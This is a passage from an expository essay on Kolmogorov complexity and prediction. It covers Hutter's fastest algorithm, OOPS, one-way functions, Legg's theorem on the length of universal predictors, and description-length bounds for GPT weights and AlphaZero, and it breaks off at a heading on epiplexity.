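So Kt is a good measure of how much computation it takes to find a program from scratch, but a poor measure of whether anyone can run it. Measuring that requires a fixed time limit, such as y in Salamon's k(x, y). Complexity theorists use a similar quantity, Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

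Levin search can't help where checking an answer takes as long as computing it. Hutter's algorithm avoids the check by looking for proofs. It starts from any program or formal specification p\* of the function to compute. Let p be any other program that provably computes the same function, with a provable limit t_p(x) on its running time. Hutter's theorem is that the algorithm takes at most

```
5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p(x)) + c_p
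```

steps on input x, where time(t_p(x)) is the number of steps it takes to work out the limit, and c_p and d_p are constants that do not depend on x. Nobody needs to know p or the proof beforehand.

The algorithm runs three processes at once:

- Process A, with 10 per cent of the time, writes out all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof ends by establishing that some program is equivalent to p\* and keeps within some time limit, A puts the program and its limit on a list.
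- Process B, also with 10 per cent, works out the listed time limits for the particular input x and keeps track of the lowest.
- Process C, with 80 per cent, runs the program that currently has the lowest limit. It tries for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switches to a better program whenever B has identified one, and prints the answer when a program halts.

The factor 2ˡ no longer multiplies the main term because only one candidate at a time gets a large share of the computer. C's repeated doubling can take up to four times t_p(x), and because C gets only 80 per cent of the computer's time, that factor rises to five.

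The exponential factor is now in the constants. If the shortest suitable proof has L bits, process A may have to go through all 2ᴸ⁺¹ or so shorter strings first, and Hutter puts c_p at 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ times a term of order L². This delay is as impractical as AIXItl's, at around 10³⁰⁹ steps for a proof of 1,000 bits and 10³⁰²⁰ for one of 10,000. The other constant, d_p, contains 2 raised to the combined length of the program and its time limit. The proof search does not depend on x, so a modified version can save its progress and spend the c_p steps only once, but it has to complete them before it runs fast.

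Hutter's illustration was the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes on the order of n^2.81. Nobody knew in 2002 whether a method with n² log n steps existed, but if it did, Hutter's algorithm would match it to within a factor of five. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which rules out n² log n. OpenAI had proved only the month before that methods with exponents this low exist. So in 2002 Hutter's algorithm could already, in theory, multiply large enough matrices in close to n^2.25 steps, 24 years before anyone could write down such a method. But even with a 1,000-bit proof, n would have to exceed 10¹³⁷ before the multiplication took longer than the proof search.

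When p\* is the shortest program that provably computes a function, combining it with the algorithm adds only a constant number of bits. The combined program is as fast as any program that provably computes the function, however long, to within the same factor and constants. Hutter calls this consequence of the theorem counter-intuitive.

Judged by growth rates alone, this shows that a program hardly needs to become longer to be fast. But the finite number of steps is larger than any real computer can perform. Salamon's k(x, y) concerns a budget of y steps, and the theorem puts no useful limit on k for any practical y. Hutter ends by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow at practical sizes, and notes that the known examples suggest it does. A recent result fits this pattern. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic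 refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### The speed prior and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose group Hutter worked at the time, considered both searches academic exercises because constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe. The speed prior he published in 2002 changes what a predictor should expect by taking running time into account, which Solomonoff's prior ignores. Each doubling of a program's running time halves its weight, so a program that takes 10¹⁸ steps has 10¹⁸ times less weight than an equally short one that finishes immediately.

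This makes the speed prior computable to any desired accuracy, because the longer a program runs without halting, the less it can contribute. The prior assumes that the data are likely to come from a process that is quick to compute. That assumption is a disadvantage in Hutter's example of the encrypted message, where the rule that decrypts the message is short but slow and so gets little weight. The prior doesn't make long programs any easier to find, because computing it means running programs in the same kind of phases as Levin search.

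The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, is designed to reduce the constant by reusing earlier solutions. Chedid traces the idea to Solomonoff, who argued in 1985 that a machine should not start from scratch on every problem. If a new program can refer to old ones, its own text is shorter, and each bit saved halves the search time.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a search method, OOPS, for solving a sequence of tasks. When a program succeeds, OOPS stores it permanently. For the next task, it spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program, which need testing only on the new task because they already solve the old ones. It spends the other half on new programs, which must solve every task so far but can call, copy and edit the stored code. A program can also redirect the search as it runs by changing the probabilities of the instructions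 that will follow it. If the old solutions are useless, splitting the time this way makes the search take about twice as long.

The main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a short recursive program generates it. Starting with 71 instructions, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week.

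Schmidhuber then trained OOPS on an easier task first, printing n ones followed by n twos. For n up to 5, OOPS kept extending a patchwork program, which grew to more than twenty instructions. At n = 6 it found a new recursive program of five instructions that worked for every n. This took about a third of a day. Within three more days it found a general Hanoi program of ten instructions, which it ran on up to 30 disks, a task that takes more than a billion moves. The first three of the ten instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier recursive program. This gave the Hanoi program a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, whereas its essential part would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ without the increase. The code length therefore fell from 44 bits to 33, and Schmidhuber estimates that the search was about 1,000 times faster.

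Schmidhuber contributed to the result by supplying instructions for moving disks, making the relevant ones more probable by hand, and choosing a training task that teaches recursion. OOPS does not generate easier subtasks, and a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone.

The sequence matters so much because search times add up across tasks instead of multiplying. Suppose a teacher could divide the 32,000-bit learning program into 800 tasks, each requiring 40 new bits and a million steps. The searches would then take about 8 × 10²⁰ steps in total, only four times the work of factoring RSA-250, instead of more than 10⁹⁶³³. But each task must require few new bits. Schmidhuber calculates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit, might find an additional 200-bit program with a running time of 10²⁰ steps within a minute, but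 would fail for centuries to find a 300-bit one. Most of the difficulty then lies in designing the 800 tasks, and nobody has a general method for that.

### Why short programs are hard to find

A search might do better if it could read the data and work out the program directly. In one of Silva's constructions, a program contains k unknown binary choices, and its score (how much of the data it reproduces) stays at zero until all k are right. With k = 100, any method that sees only scores needs about 6 × 10²⁹ trials on average. If the score responded to each choice separately, 51 trials would be enough. A method that reads the data can recover all the choices from the first number in the output, using a few arithmetic operations for each.

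Silva also proves that when only an exact match scores and only one program fits, each bit of knowledge built into the search removes at most one bit of searching. Silva's own system combines search with inference about a program's structure, and it found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 number sequences and cellular automata. One of these programs is 74.5 bits long and generates 500 digits of a chaotic pattern known as Rule 30. Levin search would have needed at least 10²⁵ steps to find it. The inference is faster because it covers only the kinds of program it can construct.

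Cryptography gives a more general reason to expect such gaps. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no fast algorithm can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most cryptographers believe they do.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is hard to compute on average, where the time limit t grows as some fixed power of the string's length. "Hard on average" means that every fast algorithm gets the answer wrong for at least a small share of strings. The equivalence also holds for finding the shortest program itself.

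One half of the proof turns program search into a one-way function. Let f take a length l and a string of bits, run the first l bits as a program for t steps, and return l together with the output. Computing f is easy, but inverting it on l and x means finding an l-bit program that prints x within t steps. Anyone who could invert f could try l = 1, 2, 3 in turn and stop at the shortest program for x. So if shortest programs are hard to find, f is hard to invert.

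The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Their outputs always have short, fast programs, consisting of the generator and the seed, while real coin tosses almost never do. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ would expose the difference at once. (Liu and Pass had to build a special generator, because an algorithm that is right about most strings might still be wrong about all the outputs of an ordinary one.)

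Most strings are incompressible, so an algorithm that always estimates the shortest program to be about as long as the string itself is nearly always close. The hard part is recognising the rare strings that have a short program. This reasoning applies to uniformly random strings, and real data may look nothing like them. Zimand (2024) partly addresses this in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, which shows that one-way functions exist exactly when near-optimal compression is hard on average for some data source that a fast program can simulate. Silva adds that, if one-way functions exist, every fast method misses almost all of some family of targets, although each target has a short, fast program.

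The same assumption limits prediction. As Liu and Pass recount, Russell Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that one-way functions exist if and only if no fast algorithm can continue the output of every fast program from its beginning with the right probabilities. A fast, fully general version of Solomonoff's predictor would therefore break the encryption that depends on one-way functions.

None of this proves hardness unconditionally. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the field, which studies how hard it is to determine an object's complexity. Theorists cannot yet rule out a fast algorithm for Kt, though they have long known that some problems in the same class have none. They also do not know whether a fast algorithm for Kᵗ would make every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, easy to solve.

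Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict between these results and the success of machine learning. The hardness results apply to learners guaranteed to learn every function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute. Practical learning algorithms have no such guarantee, and they can do well on particular kinds of data even if the general problem is intractable.

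## Legg's theorem: whether a powerful predictor must be long

The cryptographic results limit predictors that must be fast. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg studied predictors that have unlimited time but must be short programs. Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence but is not itself computable, so Legg looked for a short computable predictor that learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits, for some large n.

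A predictor here is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next bit. It learns to predict an infinite sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Nobody has to know when that point has come, and there is no limit on data, time or memory.

By this standard, a sequence with a high K can be easy to learn. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, even if its first billion bits are coin tosses. So it was conceivable that a short program could learn every sequence with K up to a very high n.

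### The opposite sequence

No such program exists. For any predictor p, one can build a sequence by repeatedly asking p for its guess and writing down the other bit:

```
x = []
while True:
    x.append(1 - p(x))
    print(x[-1])
```

The predictor p gets every bit of this sequence wrong. But adding these four lines to p gives a program for the sequence that is only 58 characters, or about 460 bits, longer than p. The sequence's K is therefore at most the K of p plus a constant c.

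If p learns every sequence with a K of n bits or less, then its opposite sequence, which it doesn't learn, must have a K of more than n. But that K is at most the K of p plus c, so the K of p must be more than n − c. With Python as the reference machine, a predictor that learns every sequence with a K of up to a million bits must have a K of at least about 999,500 bits.

A toy predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It is always wrong on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its guess. It starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. Ones are now ahead, so it guesses 1 and the next bit is 0, which brings back the tie. The cycle repeats and produces 101010…, a very simple pattern.

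One could patch the predictor by adding a rule for continuing any string of two or more bits that has alternated from the start. The opposite sequence is then 1001 followed by 101010 repeating forever, which the new rule doesn't cover. Each patch makes the predictor longer and leaves a different sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because each bit of the sequence can be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

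Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the trick in Legg's proof to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1963 that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. Legg added a comparison of the programs' lengths.

### A predictor that nearly meets the bound

Legg also showed that about n bits are enough. Of all the programs of up to n bits, let h be the number that go on printing forever. A predictor with h built in works like this after seeing k bits:

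1. Run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed at least k + 1 bits.
2. Discard those whose output disagrees with the k bits seen so far.
3. Guess the next bit printed by the first program that remains.

Once k is large enough, the h programs that finish step 1 are exactly the ones that print forever. Every wrong program ahead of the right one eventually prints something that doesn't match the data, and after that the predictor stops making mistakes. Apart from the number h, the predictor's code is short and the same for every n. Storing h takes n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000.

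Nearly all of the predictor's length is therefore in one number, h. No short program can compute h from n. If one could, the predictor could store n in a few dozen bits instead of h, and it would be much shorter than the theorem allows. The predictor consists of a loop and this one huge number, so it is hardly a composite system. The theorem shows that such a predictor must be long but not that it must have many parts, so it doesn't settle DragonGod's question of whether general intelligence is an ensemble.

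Even a single sequence can require a long predictor. To construct such a sequence, Legg combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into one predictor, which always follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what this combination guesses. Every new bit therefore adds a mistake to the predictor being followed, so every predictor shorter than n bits makes infinitely many mistakes. The sequence's K is only slightly more than n.

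### Only very slow sequences need long predictors

Lemma 6.2 in the same paper changes what the theorem means. It describes one fixed predictor with no built-in number like h. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It lists the programs that have printed those n bits and at least one more, with shorter programs first, and guesses the bit that the first program on the list printed next. If the list is empty, it guesses 1.

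Suppose some program prints the sequence and, from some point on, always reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. When n is large enough, that program is on the list. Only finitely many programs can come before it, and any that prints a wrong bit is permanently excluded. The predictor therefore learns the sequence, however long that program is. If the shortest program has a billion bits, the predictor may need more than a billion bits of data, but its own code stays the same length.

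So a sequence that this predictor can't learn must take at least 2ⁿ steps to reach its nth bit, for infinitely many n. If that happens at the 200th bit, reaching it takes more than 10⁶⁰ steps. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 5 × 10³⁴ years. Legg points out that a faster-growing limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would also work, and would lengthen the predictor by only the few bits needed to describe the function. If only predictors of at least a million bits can learn a sequence, the time needed to compute it must therefore exceed every computable limit whose description is much shorter than a million bits.

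The lemma describes the case where y in Salamon's k(x, y) is unlimited. The predictor is useless in practice because, after only 50 bits of data, it may need 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next guess.

Later work shows that a short program can match a very broad class of predictors if running time doesn't matter. In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem (2026) considers primitive recursive predictors, in which every loop has a limit on its repetitions before it starts. The class includes programs with astronomical running times. Leshem's predictor takes a weighted average of their guesses, adding predictors one at a time and shifting weight to those that do well. On every sequence, its long-run average error is no worse than that of any predictor in the class. This guarantee is weaker than Legg's because occasional mistakes may continue forever.

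The same method works for all predictors that a fixed set of sound axioms can prove will always return an answer. Axioms can be short, so a short program can compete with every such predictor, but it takes a long time to run. Leshem proves that no primitive recursive program can compete with all primitive recursive predictors.

### What the axioms cannot prove

Legg also derived an incompleteness result, with a proof modelled on Chaitin's. For any fixed set of axioms that prove only true statements, there is a value of n above which the axioms can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence of up to n bits, although such programs exist. Legg assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the proof requires the stronger condition that everything they prove is true.

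Suppose we could prove from the axioms, for some large n, that a particular predictor learns to predict every sequence with K at most n. A search program could then go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this for some predictor, and print that predictor. The search program contains the axioms, code for checking proofs, and the number n, which takes about log n bits, so the K of the printed predictor would be at most log n plus a constant. But by Legg's theorem, its K must be more than n minus a constant, which is impossible when n is large. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and reference machines, the value of n beyond which no such proof exists is of the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code.

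Legg concluded that mathematics can't be used to discover very powerful predictors, and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. This follows only if "powerful" means learning every sequence of complexity up to n bits, including those that are impossibly slow to compute. Lemma 6.2 proves mathematically that a particular predictor learns every sequence that isn't too slow to compute. Experiments couldn't replace proof anyway, since no finite number of correct guesses shows that a program will learn every sequence.

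### Does intelligence have to be complex?

People often cite the theorem as proof that great intelligence must be complex, and some conclude that AI systems will become harder to interpret as they improve. Legg's own publications encourage this reading. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) restate the theorem without the lemma about slow sequences, and see "no hope" for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) extends the theorem to agents, on the grounds that an agent has to predict its rewards.

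If we ignore computation time, Lemma 6.2 largely defeats the argument that a powerful predictor must be long. A short program can learn to predict every sequence that anyone could compute to a useful length, and the other sequences hardly affect what we would normally call intelligence.

As far as the theorem can show, the sequences the predictor misses hardly affect Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence either. That measure gives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to an environment whose K is n bits. Suppose the predictor in Lemma 6.2 takes 2,000 bits. Its opposite sequence then has a program of at most about 2,460 bits, so the theorem guarantees a loss of only about 10⁻⁷⁴⁰ of a point. The predictor may also miss sequences with shorter programs, which would have more weight, but those are all extremely slow to compute too. The toy predictor loses far more, because 101010… has a very short program.

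Legg suggested making the measure computable by replacing K with Levin complexity or the speed prior. The speed prior would give even less weight to the slow sequences that Lemma 6.2 misses.

The theorem also doesn't show that longer programs are more capable. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Complexity and Intelligence* about a similar argument based on the halting problem. A program that can tell which programs halt, for all programs up to some length, must be at least about that long. Some people infer from this that an AI can't improve itself without taking in complexity from outside. Yudkowsky replies that the result only sets an upper limit on ability. He expects a machine with 500 internal states to fall far short of solving the halting problem for all machines with up to 500 states, and would be astonished if one could do so for all machines with up to 50. Legg's bound is similar in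 that a program needs about n bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to n, but almost no program of that length can do it.

The theorem is more restrictive when computing time is limited. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so if a predictor needs one second per guess, the sequence that contradicts every guess takes barely more than one second per bit to generate. Legg notes that the bound therefore carries over to complexity measures that count running time. A predictor with no more time than it takes to generate the sequences must be about n bits long to learn all those of complexity up to n bits. The predictor in Lemma 6.2 avoids this requirement only because it has vastly more time than the sequences take to generate.

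How much this matters depends on which sequences the predictor has to predict. Opposite sequences can arise in practice. For example, an opponent with a copy of a game-playing program can use it to work out the program's next move and play against it. But most data doesn't come from a process that simulates the predictor, and the theorem leaves open how long a fast program has to be to predict ordinary data well. Such a program could be longer than the one that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues find that a model with limited computing power can learn more structural information than the generating process contains.

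Extra length does not always make up for a lack of time, either. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a version of Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem for fast predictors that can also store extra information, in amounts that grow with the problem. The same limit applies to these predictors if there are one-way functions secure against them. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) shows that, if one-way functions exist, some sequences look at least half random to every fast betting strategy, even though fast programs can print them from a tenth as many bits.

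Legg thought the only reasonable solution might be to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, but warned that this would make the analysis much harder. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) takes this approach, measuring a sequence by its structure rather than by its shortest program. An efficient predictor must then make a number of mistakes roughly proportional to that measure, while its memory and time per guess stay small if the structure is simple. Sterkenburg concludes more generally that every computable learner assumes something about its data, so studying those assumptions is more useful than trying to approximate a universal predictor.

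Legg thought the theorem left room for a short, practical design. In 2008 he wrote that a breakthrough was perhaps more likely to come from somebody discovering an elegant algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequences. The sequences it predicted well would then define the class that theorists had been trying to describe.

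## A GPT: short training code, long trained network

The GPT, or generative pre-trained transformer, is the nearest thing so far to the practical predictor that Legg hoped for in 2008. It is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, and it predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. The code that trains a GPT can be very short, while the trained network can fill hundreds of gigabytes. How simple a GPT is therefore depends on whether one measures the code or the network, and on whether one also counts the text it learned from.

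### A GPT in 200 lines

On 12 February 2026, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete GPT in 200 lines of plain Python with no outside libraries. The program learns to invent names from a list of 32,033 real ones. Each token is a single letter or a marker for the start or end of a name.

The network has 4,192 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An attention block, which lets each position draw on the letters before it, has 1,024 of them. A two-layer block that processes each position separately has 2,048. The other 1,120 are in tables that turn letters and positions into lists of numbers and turn the final list into a score for each possible next token.

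Each training step uses one name. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each of the 27 tokens. The program then computes the loss, the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to the token that came next. It works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

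Over 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss falls from around 3.3, the value for uniform guessing among 27 tokens, to around 2.37. In bits per character, it falls from about 4.75 to 3.4. The printed loss is noisy because it covers only one name at a time, and *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, by Kartones, shows a run of a slightly modified version that ends at 2.65. The trained network produces names such as "kamon" and "vialan", along with some real ones.

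Karpathy says that the file contains the whole algorithm and that "Everything else is just efficiency." The efficient versions are longer. His nanochat, which trains a small chat model from start to finish, has roughly 8,000 lines, and his llm.c has about 4,000. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that llm.c can train a 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens in an hour and a half, using eight graphics processors.

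Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, microgpt performs about 3 million useful operations a second, so the same run would take microgpt about 80,000 years. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, took about 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Finzi and colleagues. At microgpt's speed, that would take about 100 billion years.

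llm.c and microgpt do essentially the same calculation, so llm.c's advantage is a roughly fixed factor of 500 million, whereas the number field sieve's advantage over trial division grows with the number to be factored. Much of llm.c's advantage comes from the hardware. Karpathy's remark is right in this respect, and the extra thousands of lines mostly make the calculation more efficient.

The remark fits some of the differences on Karpathy's list less well. Companies filter their training text and choose how much to take from each kind of source. They then train the model further on curated conversations and on scored answers, which turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. As Karpathy points out, the algorithm hardly changes in these stages. But the data change, and this changes what the system does.

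### A bound on the complexity of trained weights

Let W be the trained weights, A the training code, D the data in the order of use, and s the random seed. Then

```
K(W) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + K(s) + c
```

As with AlphaZero, a program that contains all three can repeat the training and print the weights. The constant c covers the few instructions that connect the three.

This works only if the training is repeatable. On a large cluster, processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Reproducing the exact weights of a real run could therefore take extra bits. Repeating the run in a fixed order would give slightly different weights that should work about equally well.

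The training part of microgpt has around 6,000 characters without comments, so the code term is about 48,000 bits. Only 1,000 names affect the weights, one for each step. At about seven characters per name, including the separator, they take 57,000 bits as plain text. The program shuffles the full list of names before it draws the starting weights, so a version with only those 1,000 names would have to shuffle a dummy list of the original length to leave the random number generator in the same state. The seed is the number 42, as *How a GPT Works Line by Line* points out, so every run makes the same random choices. If Karpathy had drawn the starting weights from real coin tosses, they could have added some 200,000 bits to the bound.

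For Llama 3 70B, 10²⁵ operations correspond to roughly 20 trillion tokens. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues use for text, it predicts a loss of about 2.7 bits per token for a model of this size, so the data term is around 5 × 10¹³ bits even when the model itself is the compressor. The code term in the table is the length of nanochat. Industrial code is longer, but not by enough to affect the total.

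| Bits | microgpt | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 48,000 | about 3 million |
| Data used in training | 57,000 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Random seed | under 100 | under 100 |
| Code, data and seed | 105,000 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Weights as a file | 268,000 | 1.1 × 10¹² |

The training recipe for microgpt is less than half as long as its weights, which Python stores at 64 bits each. The large model's recipe is nearly 50 times as long as its weights, stored at 16 bits each, so the weight file gives a much better bound. Even for microgpt, the comparison depends on the precision. Rounded to 16 bits each, its weights would take only 67,000 bits, and the model would probably generate names about as well.

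### Do the training data belong to the design?

If we don't count the data, the right measure is the conditional complexity K(W | D), the length of the shortest program that prints the weights given the data as input. This is at most the combined length of the code and the seed, which is 48,000 bits for microgpt and a few million for the large model. By this measure, a GPT is about as simple as AIXItl, though only the GPT can be run in practice.

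A good reason to leave the data out is that the same code works with different data. Karpathy suggests replacing the names with cities, Pokémon or short poems, which requires no other change to the program. Similarly, the length of AIXI's formula does not include the agent's future experience, and a person's genome does not contain the books they will read. The text also existed before anyone wanted to train a model on it, so no engineer had to write it.

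On the other hand, without data the code produces a network that guesses at random. Human text is unusual data because it contains people's arguments, worked solutions and computer programs. A design that needs trillions of words from an intelligent species hardly shows that intelligence has a short description. Developers also put a lot of work into the data.

One experiment shows how much of a model's ability depends on pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, asked how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use a model's weights without counting them towards its length. They counted the Python script and any data or extra weights it contained, and treated Python and its libraries as the reference machine. On school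 mathematics problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without such a program. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 characters, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2 per cent.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried their methods on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 with random weights. Its best score was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pre-trained version. So a few hundred characters can direct a trained model to a task, but only because the weights already contain what the task requires. The smaller SmolLM3, however, needed about 6 gigabytes of additional weights to reach its best score. After the companies' further training, programs longer than 10,000 bits no longer helped much, partly because that training had included practice problems from the same test.

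The K of the finished system has to include the training data, since most of the system's information came from them. But to forecast when somebody could build such a system, it makes more sense to count only what did not exist yet. That excludes the web but includes the code, the filters, the mixture of sources and the curated conversations. Nobody has published such a count for a leading model, but it would probably be far smaller than the weights and far larger than 200 lines of code.

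### Measuring a network by its errors while it learns

The bound above treats the data and the network separately, although a network that has learned something about the data can help to compress them. Prequential coding uses this. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe it as a message from a sender to a receiver:

1. Both start with the same training code and the same untrained network.
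2. The sender encodes the next item with the network's predictions. An item with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits.
3. The receiver decodes the item with the same predictions.
4. Both train their networks on the item, so that the networks stay identical, and go on to the next one.

The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network, without anyone sending the weights. The length of the message is the sum of the losses during training, or the area under the loss curve. A network that learns slowly therefore needs a longer message than one that learns quickly, even if both end up equally good.

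For microgpt, encoding the 7,100 characters would take about 34,000 bits if the model learned nothing and 24,000 if it predicted as well from the start as it does after training. The actual message length is between the two. This lowers the bound on K to about 80,000 bits, plus a short decoding routine.

To estimate how much of the message describes the network, one can subtract what the data would cost with the finished network. For microgpt, the difference is less than 9,500 bits, a small fraction of the 268,000 in its file. A similar calculation for Llama 3 70B uses a formula that Finzi and colleagues derive from the scaling law:

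```
bits learned ≈ β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β) / ln 2
```

D is the number of training tokens. For text, the constants are β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion. With 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 100 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights at 16 bits each.

The subtraction is only a heuristic. Finzi and colleagues point out that both lengths are upper bounds on the corresponding K, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on anything. The subtraction is better justified for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected difference is then at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights. In their image classification experiments, the difference also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and new ones. But neither microgpt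 nor large language models come close to a perfect fit.

Language models also compress text less well when their size is counted. A token is about four characters of English, or 32 bits of plain text, so at 2.7 bits per token the model compresses a text to about a twelfth of its size. But a receiver without the model also needs its 140 gigabytes of weights. Sending both saves space only if the original text is larger than about 150 gigabytes. For the 20 trillion training tokens, the weights add only 2 per cent to the compressed size.

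In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) tested how well prequential codes describe the network alone. They trained networks of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The prequential code was longer than the weights written out at 32 bits each, because it has to reproduce the exact training data, including its unpredictable details.

An alternative, requential coding, describes a trained network, the student, using a second network, the teacher, which trains on real data. The student generates candidate training examples from a known random seed. The teacher selects one in such a way that the selected examples follow the teacher's own distribution, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected. This takes about as many bits as the statistical distance between the two networks' predictions, so it takes almost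 none when they agree. The receiver can then repeat the student's training without the teacher or the real data.

This took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The total was below 4 bits per parameter, a typical size for weights rounded to save memory. It was near 1 bit per parameter for language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computation efficiently. As the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, the number of bits needed to reach the same loss fell, so a network's file size is a poor guide to its K.

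Qiu and colleagues calculate the lengths of these codes without producing the files, because finding the right candidates would take time exponential in the number of bits per selection. The code also describes the student, which only approximates a network trained in the normal way. The code never gets shorter when the student forgets something, so the true K may be lower than the calculated length.

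### The AlphaZero puzzle

A language model can get information from its data, but AlphaZero has no outside data, so the K of its network stays close to that of the game's rules and the learning rule. Finzi and colleagues put the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes and the networks at tens of millions of parameters, or at least 300 million bits at 32 bits each. Training took thousands of hours of computation on Google's AI chips and turned a network that moved at random into one that plays better than any human, but it added almost nothing to the network's K.

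The puzzle arises because K sets no time limit, and chess shows what happens to program length when there is one. With unlimited time, a short program can play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, a method called minimax. If the program has a few thousand chip-hours before its first move, AlphaZero's training code is enough for superhuman play, and it is still short. If it has to answer within seconds of starting, it has no time to train and must already contain the network. (All of these are upper bounds, and a hand-written chess engine may be shorter than the network at the same strength.)

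Salamon's k(x, y) therefore depends on whether the budget y covers training. If it does, k is small for AlphaZero. The long program is needed only to get the result without repeating the training, which is what users of a trained system normally want. For language models, the program is long even with the larger budget, because it still has to contain the training data.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist (and not the author of *Is Complexity an Illusion?*), proposed a measure in 1988 that gives one answer to the puzzle. The logical depth of an object is the time that a nearly shortest program takes to produce it. With an allowance of b extra bits, the definition is

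```
depth_b(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + b }
```

A million coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program just prints them. A million repetitions of 01 are shallow too. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep. A program that contains the weights can print them at once, but it is hundreds of millions of bits too long to qualify, and the only known short program has to run the training. Nobody can prove that the weights are deep, because a program about as short as the training program might produce them faster.

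On this account, training makes the weights logically deeper but adds almost nothing to their Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett also proved that a fast process can't easily turn a shallow object into a deep one, which fits with no one having found a way to skip the training.

But depth doesn't measure what the computation achieved. If somebody reversed the rewards and trained AlphaZero to lose, the weights would presumably be just as deep. Because depth is a number of steps, it also doesn't measure how much a player has to know about chess.

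### Epiplexity

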